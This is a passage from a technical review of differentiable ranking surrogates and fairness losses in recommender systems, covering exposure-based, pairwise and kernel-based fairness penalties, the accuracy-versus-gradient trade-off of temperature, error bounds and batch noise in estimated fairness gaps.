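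$D$ is the KL divergence, $p^G_c$ is group $c$'s share of exposure, and $t^G_c$ is its target. The vectors $\mathbf{p}^{(c)}$ and $\mathbf{t}^{(c)}$ contain the actual and target shares within the group, and $\bar t^G_c$ is the sum of its members' individual targets. The mismatch is zero if the group targets agree with the individual ones.

In the experiments, the individual and group targets don't agree. Each provider's target is $1/L$, but each group's is one third. Suppose there are five providers: one in the head with 60% of the exposure, three in the middle with 20%, 10% and 5%, and one in the tail with 5%. The total divergence from equal shares is 0.451, which splits into 0.275 between groups, 0.050 within groups and 0.126 from the mismatch between the two sets of targets. PFA's fairness loss keeps the first two terms, each with its own weight, and drops the third.

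Dropping the third term changes the training objective because the term depends on how much exposure each group gets, although the paper describes it as unavoidable misalignment. The loss is now lowest when each group has a third of the exposure and divides it equally among its members. Because the middle group has three times as many providers as the head or the tail, each of its members then gets a third as much exposure as a provider in those groups. In the example, the middle provider with 20% has an equal share but counts as overexposed under the new loss, because its target is now 11%. Even if every provider met its target, the Gini index would be 0.27. A platform that wants equal exposure for every provider would need to set the group targets in proportion to group size, which the method allows.

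The two weights mostly worked as intended. More weight on the first term moved exposure from the head to the other groups, and more weight on the second spread it more evenly within groups. But with the first term switched off, exposure within the middle and tail groups became less even. This may be because the formula multiplies each group's inequality by that group's share of exposure, so training can reduce the penalty for an uneven group by showing that group less.

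To protect accuracy, PFA adds a smooth NDCG loss computed from the same soft matrix:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fair}}+\lambda_{\mathrm{acc}}\,(1-\widehat{\mathrm{NDCG}})$$

Here the weight multiplies the accuracy term (NDCG) instead of the fairness term. The paper recommends a weight between 0.0001 and 0.001, because the NDCG term has much larger gradients than the fairness term. At 0.01 and above, the adapter changes almost nothing. Training on the NDCG term alone made exposure more unequal, and training on the fairness term alone reduced accuracy. Like SmoothI, PFA averages the relevance labels before converting them to gains. Ann's real NDCG@2 is 1, but the surrogate gives 0.89.

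### Comparing pairs instead of positions

In *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues at Google (2019) trained on pairs of items, without soft positions or exposures. They measured how often the model scores an item the user clicked above one the user didn't click. The fairness gap is the difference in this accuracy between clicked items from one group and clicked items from another.

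Pairwise fairness metrics separate pairs of items within a group from pairs across groups. Suppose one user clicks $A_1$ in the list $A_2, A_3, B_1, A_1, B_2, B_3$, and another clicks $B_1$ in the list $A_1, A_2, A_3, B_1, B_2, B_3$. Both clicked items are in fourth place, above two of the five other items. But $A_1$ ranks above two of the three items from group B, while $B_1$ ranks below every item from group A. Only the accuracy across groups, which is the share of cross-group pairs where the clicked item ranks higher, shows that the second list puts all of group B below group A.

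Pairwise accuracy counts correctly ordered pairs, so it has no useful slope either. Beutel and colleagues instead penalise the correlation between the clicked item's lead in score and the difference in group membership between the two items. The pairs come from an experiment in which the system showed two randomly chosen candidates in second and third place, in random order, so that the clicks would not simply reflect its own ranking. In a live recommender, when the two items came from different groups, the model was 35.6% more accurate if the clicked item was outside a small subgroup than if it was inside. The penalty reduced this advantage to 2.6%, in part by making the model less accurate for items outside the subgroup. The difference for pairs from the same group, which the penalty did not target, changed little, from 14.9% to 16.7%.

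Correlation can miss important differences. Suppose the clicked item always leads by 0.1 in one group, while in the other it leads by 0.3 half the time and trails by 0.1 the other half. The average lead is 0.1 in both groups, so the correlation is zero, but the accuracies are 100% and 50%. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, therefore compare the full distributions. Their framework, MinDiff, uses the maximum mean discrepancy:

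$$\mathrm{MMD}=\overline{k(x,x')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)}+\overline{k(y,y')},\qquad k(x,y)=e^{-(x-y)^2/\ell^2}$$

The bars denote averages over pairs of leads, with $x$ from one group and $y$ from the other. The function $k$ is 1 for identical leads and falls toward 0 as the difference between them grows. The value is zero only if the two distributions match. With $\ell=0.1$, the example gives 1 − 0.04 + 0.50 = 1.46. In a live recommender, the correlation penalty reduced the gap in pairwise accuracy by 60%, and the new penalty reduced the remaining gap by 65%.

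MinDiff takes less computation than the exposure methods because it needs only the scores of the items in each pair. Matching the distributions is stricter than matching accuracy, which depends only on how often the lead is positive, but a pair still counts the same at the top of the list as at the bottom. Beutel and colleagues show that equal pairwise accuracy implies equal average positions for clicked items with the same level of engagement, but exposure can still be very unequal when average positions are equal. For example, if one provider's two items are in places 1 and 99 and another's are both in place 50, both providers have an average position of 50, but with the NDCG discount the first provider's average exposure is 0.58 and the second's is 0.18.

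## How far do smooth metrics stray from the real ones?

A smooth metric can be far from the real one at the settings researchers use for training. Much of the error comes from the temperature. Cutting the list at K can add more, and some systems train on an easier metric than the one they report. In theory, a developer can make the approximation as close as desired, but the gradient fades as the approximation gets closer. In most experiments that varied the closeness, the closest approximation did not produce the best model.

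### Accuracy against a usable slope

Bea's item X is third in her list, so her real NDCG is 0.50. The table shows her ApproxNDCG at four levels of steepness, which is the inverse of the temperature. The last column shows the rate at which X's soft position improves as its score rises from its current value, in places per point.

| Steepness | Soft position of X | Surrogate NDCG | Places gained per point of score |
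|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.77 | 0.522 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 2.73 | 0.527 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 0.500 | 0.0045 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 0.500 | 4 × 10⁻⁴¹ |

At steepness 100, the surrogate matches the real metric to three decimal places, but its slope is almost zero. Raising the steepness from 1 to 10 makes the surrogate slightly less accurate, because at steepness 1 the errors from items above and below X partly cancel.

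The slope of one comparison is $\alpha/4$ when two scores tie, and it falls roughly as $\alpha e^{-\alpha d}$ when the score difference $d$ is large. At steepness 100, a tied pair has a slope of 25 and a pair 0.1 apart has a slope of 0.0045. Training then gets large gradients from a few near-ties and almost nothing from the other pairs. This concentration of slope near ties causes both the exploding gradients that Yu (2020) warns of in *Optimize What You Evaluate With* and the vanishing gradients that Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski warn of.

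Yu also measured the error in the soft positions. The test used lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 and compared each number's soft position with its real one. Dividing the reported totals by the length of the list gives the average error per item, in places:

| Steepness | Lists of 123 | Lists of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 189 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 18 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
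| 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 0.002 | 0.014 |

Longer lists need a steeper smoothing function because their scores are closer together. A steepness that works for 100 search results may therefore blur the ranking far too much for a catalogue of thousands of films.

The same happens with soft permutation matrices. In the six-document example from Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski, the last position should get a relevance of 0. NeuralSort gives it 1.28 at temperature 1, 0.31 at 0.1 and 0.0001 at 0.01.

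*Structural Incompatibility of Differentiable Sorting and Within-Vector Rank Normalization* (Kim, 2025) implies that a better design could not avoid the trade-off. Kim asks whether soft sorting operators can replace ranks as inputs to a model, which is a different use from training on a metric. An operator that ignores the scale of the scores should give the same output after any transformation that preserves their order. Kim proves that such an operator can depend only on the ranks. A list has finitely many rankings, so the output stays constant, with zero slope, until two items swap. Any surrogate with a usable slope must therefore respond to the differences between scores as well as to their order.

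In Kim's example with two items, doubling both scores changes the output by 0.251 without changing their order. Ranking surrogates behave the same way. For the five candidates with scores 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, ApproxNDCG at steepness 1 is 0.72. Doubling every score raises it to 0.89, although the real NDCG is 1 in both cases. A surrogate may therefore improve during training only because the scores have spread out.

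### What the error bounds guarantee

Qin and colleagues proved a bound on the error of a soft position, which Yu restates:

$$|\hat\pi_i-\pi_i|\le\frac{n-1}{e^{\alpha d}+1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of items and $d$ is the smallest difference between two scores. The bound holds because a comparison between scores at least $d$ apart is off by at most $1/(e^{\alpha d}+1)$, and each item is compared with the $n-1$ others. In the earlier example with five documents, the bound is 0.0036, about three times the largest actual error.

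For a full catalogue the bound is much weaker. Suppose the 3,706 MovieLens films have scores between 1 and 5. Even if the scores are evenly spaced, which makes the smallest difference between any two scores as large as possible, the steepness must exceed 8,250 for the bound to fall below half a place. If the scores are random over that range, the smallest difference averages about 0.0000003, and the required steepness is around 30 million. If two scores tie, the bound is $(n-1)/2$ at any steepness.

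The actual errors are far smaller than the bound, because the bound is calculated as if every pair of numbers were as close as the closest pair. In Yu's lists of 1,000 numbers, the smallest difference is typically about a millionth. At steepness 100,000, that gives a bound of about 475 places, while the measured average error is 0.014 places.

An error in position also matters more at the top of the list. An error of a tenth of a place changes NDCG by about 0.07 near first place, but by only about 0.0004 near twentieth. Because smoothing pushes the top item down, the surrogate understates NDCG most for good lists.

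SmoothI, the method that fills positions one after another with a softmax, comes with a more elaborate theorem. Thonet and colleagues assume positive scores. Let $S_{\min}$ be the smallest score, $\rho$ the smallest ratio between a higher score and a lower one, and $m=\min\{1,(\rho-1)/2\}$. If

$$\alpha>\frac{2^{K-1}\,\big[\ln(K-1)-\ln\kappa\big]}{S_{\min}\,m}$$

then the soft weights of the top K items in the first K positions differ from the true 0 or 1 by at most

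$$\varepsilon=(K-1)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha\,S_{\min}\,m}{2^{K-1}}\right)$$

and the error in NDCG@K is at most $\varepsilon$ times the number of items. The constant $\kappa$ is the smallest of $\delta$, $0.5-\delta$ and $(1-\delta)\frac{c-1}{c+1}$, with $c=\left(\frac{\rho+1}{2}\right)^{1/(K-1)}$. As before, $\delta$ is the small constant that keeps SmoothI from selecting an item twice.

The error falls exponentially as $\alpha$ grows, which sounds reassuring. But $\alpha$ must first pass a threshold that roughly doubles with every extra position. Take 20 items with scores from 1 to about 6, each 10% above the next, and $\delta=0.1$:

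| K | Smallest $\alpha$ the theorem covers |
|---|---|
| 2 | 153 |
| 5 | 2,109 |
| 10 | 84,000 |
| 20 | 102 million |

At K = 20, the factor $2^{K-1}$ alone is 524,288. Closer scores raise the threshold further. If 3,706 films have scores between 1 and 5, the smallest ratio is at most 1.0004, and the threshold at K = 20 is at least 36 billion. Thonet and colleagues note that one can multiply the scores by a constant instead of raising $\alpha$. This sharpens the softmax in the same way, so it causes the same gradient problem.

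The factor comes from a loose bound in the proof. For every position already filled, SmoothI multiplies the score of an item not yet selected by about $1-\delta$. The proof assumes only that this multiplier is above one half, so it allows for the lead shrinking to 1/524,288 of its original size after 19 positions. With $\delta=0.1$, the multiplier is close to 0.9 and the lead shrinks only to about 0.9¹⁹, or 14%. In the example with 20 items, an $\alpha$ of a few hundred would probably be enough. The theorem is therefore of little use for judging how accurate SmoothI is at practical settings.

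In *Listwise Learning to Rank Based on Approximate Rank Indicators*, Thonet, Cinar and colleagues used SmoothI to train BERT, a 2018 language model, to rank news articles for 250 queries. They set $\alpha$ to 1 and computed the loss on four documents at a time. For the theorem to apply to four scores that each double the previous one, the lowest would have to exceed 62, which would put the highest above about 500.

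SmoothI still did best, with an NDCG@20 of 0.480, compared with 0.462 for ApproxNDCG and 0.464 for an ordinary pairwise loss. Both differences were statistically significant, so a surrogate can evidently train a good ranker at a setting that no theorem covers.

### Cutting the list at K

ApproxNDCG needs a second sigmoid to apply a cut-off, and errors in the soft positions carry over to that sigmoid. In a large catalogue, the result can be meaningless.

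Yu used a steepness of 10 for ApproxNDCG on search data. At that steepness, with the same 3,706 evenly spaced scores, thousands of lower-scoring films each add a little to the top film's soft position, bringing it to 65. The film in twentieth place gets a soft position of 75. With a cut-off at 20.5, the soft Hit@20 is practically zero for every user, even one whose wanted film ranks first. Without the cut-off, that user gets a surrogate NDCG of 0.17 instead of 1.

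The steepness must exceed about 33 for even the top film to count as inside the first 20, and about 126 for all of the real top 20 to count. The scores in this example are evenly spaced. If they followed a bell curve instead, the top films' scores would be further apart and their soft positions would be more accurate.

Soft permutation matrices don't need the second sigmoid, but even an accurate cut-off leaves the items below it with almost no gradient, including the relevant ones that most need to move up. Suppose a wanted film is in 100th place. Moving it up one place adds about 0.0003 to full NDCG, but less than 10⁻³⁴ to NDCG@20 with a sigmoid cut-off of steepness 1.

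This may explain why training on the full list often works better, even when only the top results are evaluated. Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski trained NeuralNDCG with different cut-offs on the WEB30K search data. NDCG@5, multiplied by 100, was 50.3 after training on NDCG@5, 50.9 after training on NDCG@10 and 51.6 after training on the full list. Results on their other dataset, Istella, were less consistent, and one variant did best with a cut-off at 10. Thonet and colleagues found that training SmoothI on full-list NDCG gave the best results on all the metrics they tested.

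### Training on one metric and testing on another

FADE has a different source of error. Yoo and colleagues train its fairness loss on Hit@1 among five candidates at temperature 3, but report NDCG@20 and F1@20 (F1 combines the share of shown items that the user wanted with the share of wanted items shown). In the test, they also rank the wanted items against only 100 random films that the user has not interacted with, rather than the whole catalogue.

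The three settings reward very different things. The table assumes exact sorting, one film that the user wants, and a catalogue of 3,628 films, as in FADE's data.

| Place of the wanted film in the catalogue | Chance of a hit among five | Average NDCG@20 among 101 films | NDCG@20 in the full catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| 363 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0 |
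| 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0 |

Moving the film from 1,000th to 363rd place raises the training metric by 0.38 but makes no difference to a user who sees 20 films. Moving it from 20th to first raises the training metric by only 0.02, though it raises the full NDCG@20 by 0.77. FADE's test metric reflects what users see more closely than the training metric does, but it still gives a considerable score to a film in 363rd place.

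The temperature moves the training metric further from a real hit. If the wanted item leads four equally scored candidates by $L$ points, its soft hit is

$$\frac{1}{1+4e^{-L/\tau}}$$

At temperature 3, a lead of 2 points gives a soft hit of 0.33, and a soft hit of 0.9 requires a lead of nearly 11 points, although the real Hit@1 is 1 for any lead. The loss therefore keeps falling as the lead grows, long after the item has reached first place.

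Random candidates also add noise. Kim shows that a soft ranking operator can rank the same score near the top in one batch and near the bottom in another. This is not a flaw if the operator ranks the whole catalogue, because an item's real position also depends on the rest of the list. But with four random competitors, a film's soft hit varies from draw to draw even when the film is unchanged.

Yoo and colleagues acknowledge they chose this setup for efficiency, and argue that training on Hit@1 can also improve metrics that cover more of the list. Their NDCG@20 and F1@20 results support this in their own test, which uses 100 random films, but don't establish it for a full catalogue.

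### Does a closer approximation train a better model?

Yoo and colleagues tested three surrogates in FADE. Their own surrogate, soft hit, matched or beat NeuralNDCG on both recommendation quality and the gap between groups, and ran about four times faster. ApproxNDCG generally left a larger gap, and although it sometimes left a smaller one, it then lowered recommendation quality too much.

FADE's developers credit their soft hit's advantage to dropping Sinkhorn scaling, which evens out the column totals. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, found instead that scaling helped when they used NeuralNDCG to train language models on ranked answers. A small model's answers beat those of its starting version 64% of the time with scaling and 57% without it. The two results may be compatible. Uneven column totals matter little in FADE because it uses only the first row of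 the matrix and has one wanted item. They matter more in Zhao and colleagues' study, which used all eight rows and graded labels.

Raising the temperature, which blurs the metric, also helped FADE. With matrix factorisation on MovieLens, recommendations for both men and women improved as the temperature rose to 2, then levelled off. Yoo and colleagues explain that at low temperatures the wanted item starts with almost no weight, which leaves little gradient. If the wanted item scores one point below one candidate and ties with the other three, its soft hit is 0.19 at temperature 3 but 0.00005 at temperature 0.1.

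But the temperature also changes the strength of the fairness loss. If the wanted item scores one point above four tied candidates, the slope of its soft hit is 0.24 at temperature 1, 0.064 at temperature 3 and 0.017 at temperature 10. In this case, raising the temperature above 1 acts much like lowering the fairness weight. Unless the developer adjusts that weight at each temperature, better recommendations could simply reflect a weaker fairness loss.

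Zhao and colleagues' experiments isolate the effect of the temperature more cleanly. For each prompt, they took eight answers that a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences) had graded between 0 and 1, and trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to rank them in the same order. An answer's score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the starting model was. In both surrogates, doubling $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling the steepness, so testing different values of $\beta$ also tests steepness. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which another model preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

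| $\beta$ | ApproxNDCG, steepness 25 | NeuralNDCG, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.6 | 59.6 |
| 0.05 | 58.7 | 63.9 |
| 0.1 | 61.5 | 64.3 |
| 0.2 | 60.0 | – |
| 0.5 | 58.7 | 58.4 |
| 1.0 | 56.6 | – |

With 1,968 test prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about one point, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. The fall on both sides of 0.1 is too large to put down to that. Zhao and colleagues also varied NeuralNDCG's temperature directly and found that win rates tended to fall as the surrogate came closer to real NDCG. (They write that ApproxNDCG becomes less accurate as the steepness rises, but their own formula implies the reverse.)

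They suggest two reasons. A closer approximation has more flat stretches, where the gradient is zero. It also forces answers of nearly equal quality into distinct steps, which can make a good answer less likely.

The second reason may not apply to recommenders, where a click is usually just a yes or a no. Zhao and colleagues also measured a different outcome, the quality of the model's text rather than its ranking, so a closer match to NDCG could have improved the ranking and still produced worse answers.

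In tests on search data, which do measure ranking, Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski tried settings from 0.01 to 100 for ApproxNDCG's steepness and NeuralNDCG's temperature, and found nothing better than 1 for either. They report tuning on the test set, which may have slightly inflated their results. For NeuralNDCG, they kept all item scores between −1 and 1 and trained on lists of 240 items. If the scores are evenly spaced, a temperature of 1 spreads each position's weight over items about eight places to either side, so the best surrogate they found was still quite blurred.

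Thonet and colleagues compared ways of computing soft positions on four search datasets. They tested the ApproxNDCG formula with its original sigmoid and with positions from SoftSort and two other sorting methods. On WEB30K, NDCG@5 was 0.523 with the sigmoid and between 0.456 and 0.500 with the sorting methods, while SmoothI reached 0.530. The newer sorting methods showed no advantage, but the comparison somewhat favours SmoothI and the original ApproxNDCG, because they chose the best of several target metrics for each of those two and used only one for the sorting methods.

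Yu's experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of a surrogate's accuracy. It computes the metric from exact positions but takes the gradient from a sigmoid of steepness 1, a form of straight-through estimation. Removing all the error from the metric's value made little difference. On WEB30K, the NDCG version performed about as well as ApproxNDCG at steepness 10. Versions built on precision, average precision and a third metric did worse than the standard losses.

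Changing the gradient helped much more. Yu identified two faults in the ordinary gradient. First, it pushes every relevant document to rank above all the others, including more relevant ones. Yu removed the push between equally relevant documents and reversed it where it pointed the wrong way. Second, the gradient is smallest for the pairs most badly out of order. If the more relevant document trails by 5 points, the ordinary slope is 0.0066. Yu replaced this slope with $2(1-\sigma(x))$, where $x$ is the more relevant document's lead, which gives 1.99 for the same pair.

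With both changes, all four versions improved significantly, and the NDCG and average-precision versions did about as well as LambdaMART, a boosted-tree method that had been the strongest baseline. Training on NDCG lost its expected advantage when the test metric was NDCG.

The new slope is exactly twice BPR's. Unlike BPR, Yu's method multiplies each push by a weight from NDCG's discount, which is largest near the top of the list.

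LambdaRank, an older method, also weights a pairwise loss by how much swapping the two items would change the metric. Although it doesn't approximate NDCG, it reached an NDCG@5 of 51.55 on WEB30K in tests by Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski, against 51.56 for NeuralNDCG. But LambdaLoss, a later method of the same family, fell well behind SmoothI and ApproxNDCG on that dataset in tests by Thonet and colleagues, so weighting pairs by their effect on the metric doesn't guarantee a better ranker either.

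## Does closing the smooth gap close the real gap?

Closing the smooth gap can shrink the real gap, but doesn't guarantee it. In Yoo and colleagues' experiments with FADE, training on the smooth gap cut the real gap, measured on later data, by an average of 49% compared with the same updates without a fairness loss. But a model can also have a smooth gap of zero and a large real gap, or a nonzero smooth gap even though both groups get equally good lists.

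### Errors that cancel

Let $M_u$ be the real metric for user $u$, $\tilde M_u$ its smooth surrogate, and $e_u=M_u-\tilde M_u$ the surrogate's error. Averaging over the two groups and subtracting gives the gap error:

$$\underbrace{(\overline{M}_0-\overline{M}_1)}_{\text{real gap}}-\underbrace{(\overline{\tilde M}_0-\overline{\tilde M}_1)}_{\text{surrogate gap}}=\bar e_0-\bar e_1$$

The error in the surrogate gap is the difference between the two groups' average errors. If the surrogate understates both groups' hit rates by 0.60, the gap is exactly right, but if it understates one by 0.60 and the other by 0.70, the gap is off by 0.10. A crude surrogate can therefore measure a gap well, while a surrogate with average errors of only 0.02 and −0.02 is off by 0.04, more than some of the gaps that developers try to close.

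### Equal lists with unequal scores

Suppose Cara is in group 0 and Dina in group 1. Each has five candidate items, and the one she wants has the highest score. Cara's scores are 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and Dina's are 1, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. Both have a real Hit@1 of 1, so the real gap is zero. At FADE's temperature of 3, Cara's soft hit is 0.40 and Dina's is 0.30, so the surrogate gap is 0.10.

Ann and Bea, from the first example, also have a surrogate gap of 0.10 at this temperature, but their real gap is 1. A developer who looked only at the surrogate gap could not tell the two cases apart.

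Doubling all of Dina's scores would close her smooth gap with Cara without changing either list. This would lower the fairness loss as much as a real improvement would. The loss equalises how far the wanted items outscore the others, which one might call the model's confidence, rather than the quality of the recommendations.

The surrogate gap can even have the wrong sign. Suppose Cara's wanted item scores 1 and her other four items score 0.9. Dina's wanted item scores 2.9, and her other four score 3, 0, 0 and 0. Cara has a hit and Dina doesn't, but their soft hits are 0.21 and 0.45. A squared penalty would raise Cara's soft hit and lower Dina's, which helps Cara even though she already has the better list. FADE's one-sided loss would still favour Dina.

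These errors matter for fairness if one group tends to have smaller leads than the other, as a group with less data may. Each interaction pushes a chosen item's score up, while the penalty on large parameters pulls scores together, so a user with few interactions may end up with small leads. In a toy model, a user with $n$ interactions has the lead $m$ that minimises $n\ln(1+e^{-m})+5m^2$. The lead is 2.13 with 200 interactions and 0.67 with 20. Against four tied rivals at temperature 3, these leads give soft hits of 0.34 and 0.24, though both users have real hits.

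This is still a hypothesis. With the MovieLens averages of 145 ratings per man and 122 per woman, the same toy model gives a false gap of only 0.01. The effect could also go the other way, because a weakly regularised model can memorise a short history and give the items in it very large leads. Comparing the two groups' average leads in a trained model would be an easy test.

### What is known from classification

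Most of the theory about gap errors concerns classifiers that accept or reject people, such as loan applicants, by comparing a score with a threshold. The usual fairness gap, known as demographic parity, is the difference between two groups' acceptance rates. Acceptance, like a hit, is a step function of the score, so gradient descent needs a smooth substitute here too.

In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) derive the same identity for classifiers and call the difference the surrogate-fairness gap. They pay special attention to large-margin points, people whose scores are very far from the threshold. One popular surrogate uses the score itself, so these people can dominate a group's average. Suppose one person in a group of ten scores 9 and the other nine score −1, while in another group five people score 1 and five score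 −1. Both groups average zero, but with a threshold of zero the classifier accepts 10% of the first group and 50% of the second.

In tests with this linear surrogate, large-margin points made up 7.6% of the Adult census data, 5.1% of the COMPAS data on reoffending and 0.8% of a bank's marketing data. Nearly all of these points were people the classifier accepted.

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, had already shown that a classifier can satisfy such a relaxed condition perfectly and still be very unfair. Adding a constant to every score moves both groups' averages equally, so the linear surrogate gap stays the same while acceptance rates change. In the example above, adding 2 to every score accepts everybody, and subtracting 2 accepts one person from the first group and nobody from the second. They also found that for complex models, limiting the relaxed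 gap had almost no effect on the real gap. They attribute this to a flexible model's ability to satisfy the limit by changing a few people's scores a lot.

*Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) still uses groups' mean scores as its surrogate and warns that a lower penalty doesn't guarantee a smaller gap in decisions.

Bounded surrogates such as the sigmoid do better because no single person can contribute more than 1. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) used a hyperbolic tangent, also for accuracy, and it tracked the real gap on toy data more closely than the older relaxations. A small surrogate gap guarantees a small real one if the surrogate is at least $1-\gamma$ for everyone accepted and at most $\gamma$ for everyone rejected. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex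 Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) states that a surrogate gap of at most $\varepsilon$ then keeps the real gap within $\varepsilon+\gamma$.

That is slightly too optimistic. Take two groups of nine and $\gamma=0.1$. In one group everyone is accepted with a surrogate value of 0.9. In the other, eight people are accepted with a value of 1 and one is rejected with a value of 0.1. Both groups average 0.9, so the surrogate gap is zero, but the real gap is 1/9, or 0.11. The surrogate errs by at most $\gamma$ in one direction for accepted people and in the other direction for rejected people, which gives

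$$|\text{real gap}|\le\frac{\varepsilon+\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

For small $\gamma$ the correction hardly matters. Yao and colleagues give a bound with $\varepsilon/2$ in place of $\varepsilon$, which cannot be right for a surrogate between 0 and 1. With a perfectly sharp sigmoid, the surrogate gap equals the real gap, so a limit of 0.10 on the surrogate gap allows a real gap of 0.10.

Khatti and colleagues also tested how much the surrogate's sharpness matters. During training, they required one group's acceptance rate, as measured by the surrogate, to be at least a chosen fraction of the other's. They then measured the real ratio, which fell far short of the target with an ordinary sigmoid but matched it closely when scores were multiplied by 50 before the sigmoid.

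The likely reason is that their models output numbers between 0 and 1. If the threshold is one half, the ordinary sigmoid turns these into values between 0.38 and 0.62. The surrogate ratio could then never fall below 0.61, even if the classifier accepted everyone in one group and nobody in the other. FADE's soft hits are compressed in much the same way at temperature 3.

### What carries over to ranking

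The bound for classifiers carries over to Hit@K because its proof uses only the errors. If the soft value is at least 0.95 for every hit and at most 0.05 for every miss, and the surrogate gap is at most 0.02, the real gap is at most 0.074. But FADE's settings are far from meeting this condition, since even a soft hit of 0.9 requires a lead of nearly 11 points.

NeuralSort avoids the problem of a constant added to all scores because it depends only on the differences between a user's scores, but multiplying the scores does cause errors. Large-margin points are harmless for a soft hit because it can't exceed 1, but they can still dominate a comparison of the groups' ordinary training losses.

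It is less clear whether a sharper surrogate would help a recommender as much as it helped Khatti and colleagues. They report no extra difficulty in training, but they used small models and, in their main tests, the full dataset at every step. The ranking experiments in the previous section mostly favoured blurrier surrogates.

Franks and Miroshnikov (2025), in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*, reduce the dependence on a single threshold by averaging the gap in acceptance rates over all the thresholds a lender might use. They prove that the smoothed version of this average converges to the real one as the smoothed step gets steeper. Multi-FR similarly averages over several list lengths for user groups, but Franks and Miroshnikov's theorem doesn't cover rankings.

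A different kind of guarantee concerns the model that training would find with unlimited data. In *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask when minimising a smooth accuracy loss plus a smooth fairness term gives the same decisions as minimising the real versions. For demographic parity, one condition is that, at the threshold, the difference between the accuracy surrogate's slopes for the two classes equals the difference between the fairness surrogate's slopes for the two groups. If the fairness surrogate is twice as steep as this condition requires, training with a fairness weight of 0.5 gives the decisions that are right for a weight of 1.

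Song and colleagues prove that, when the conditions hold, driving the surrogate objective toward its minimum also drives the real objective toward its minimum. Both objectives reflect a chosen trade-off between accuracy and fairness, so the proof does not guarantee a gap of zero. Their analysis uses convex losses for single decisions. A soft hit is not convex in the scores and depends on the other items in the list, so a similar theorem for ranking would need a new proof.

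### Noise in small batches

Even an exact surrogate would leave another problem, because training estimates the gap from a small batch at each step. Take 256 interactions, a quarter of them from women, which is about their share in MovieLens. With hit rates near one half, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{64}+\frac{0.25}{192}}\approx0.07$$

Yao and colleagues give the same expression as an upper bound for acceptance rates. If the true gap is 0.02, about 39% of such batches will show a gap in the wrong direction. Drawing 128 interactions from each group helps only a little, reducing the standard error to 0.063. Soft hits at temperature 3 are less noisy than real hits, but the surrogate gap is usually smaller too.

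How much damage the noise does depends on the penalty. Khatti and colleagues prove that the gradient of the gap itself is correct on average if every batch contains fixed numbers from each group. With FADE's nearly straight one-sided loss, most of the noise therefore averages out. A squared penalty is different. If $g$ is the true surrogate gap, $v_0$ and $v_1$ are the variances of soft hits within the groups, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers in the batch, the average penalty is

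$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g^2]=g^2+\frac{v_0}{n_0}+\frac{v_1}{n_1}$$

With real hits and a gap of 0.02, the first term is 0.0004 and the other two add up to 0.0052, so 93% of the penalty comes from noise. Gradient descent reduces the whole sum, so it also makes soft hits more alike within each group, especially the smaller one, because $n$ is smaller there. It can do this by shrinking everybody's leads until all soft hits are close to one fifth, which doesn't make the recommendations fairer.

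*Metrizing Fairness* (2022) proves that the penalty computed from a sample is a biased estimate of the true one, and constructs unbiased batch gradients for a special case. For the squared gap, an easy fix is to estimate $g$ from one batch and its gradient from another, independent one. Because the errors are then independent, the product of the two estimates is correct on average.

One could also ignore gaps that noise could explain. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which covers classifiers and many overlapping groups, penalises only the part of a gap that exceeds a threshold based on statistical significance. In one version, the threshold is a multiple of the standard error. For the batch of 256, the usual multiple of 1.96 gives a threshold of 0.14, so a true gap of 0.10 would mostly go unpenalised. The idea makes more sense with an estimate that combines many batches.

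That paper also bounds the difference between its smooth penalty and the exact one, and the bound shrinks as the smoothing decreases. However, the proof assumes a threshold calculated from the whole population. The training loss instead uses a threshold from a likelihood-ratio test, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

### The worst-off group in a batch

With more than two groups, a developer may prefer to help whichever group is worst off, an aim known as max-min fairness. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Jensen Gap for Max-Min Group Fairness Optimization in Recommendation*, study this for groups of items, such as genres or the products of one seller. They start from a limit on the loss of the worst-off group and show that one can rewrite the problem as minimising

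$$\sum_g b_g\,\ell_g^{\,1+t},\qquad t\ge 0$$

where $\ell_g$ is group $g$'s total loss and the $b_g$ are weights. When $t$ is above zero, the formula is no longer a plain sum over users, so adding up the results of separate batches gives a different answer. If a group's loss is 4 and $t=1$, the full dataset gives 16, but two batches with a loss of 2 each give 4 + 4 = 8. Xu and colleagues call the difference between the two minimum values the Jensen gap, after the inequality about averages of curved functions.

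This difference would be harmless if every batch had the same mix of losses, because the batch total would then be the full total divided by a constant, and the same model would minimise both. It can do harm when batches differ. Suppose the average loss is 1.0 for sports items and 0.9 for news items. In one batch, the losses are 0.8 for sports and 1.1 for news, and in the next they are 1.2 and 0.7. A method that helps the worst-off group in each batch would use the first step to help news, even though sports is worse off overall.

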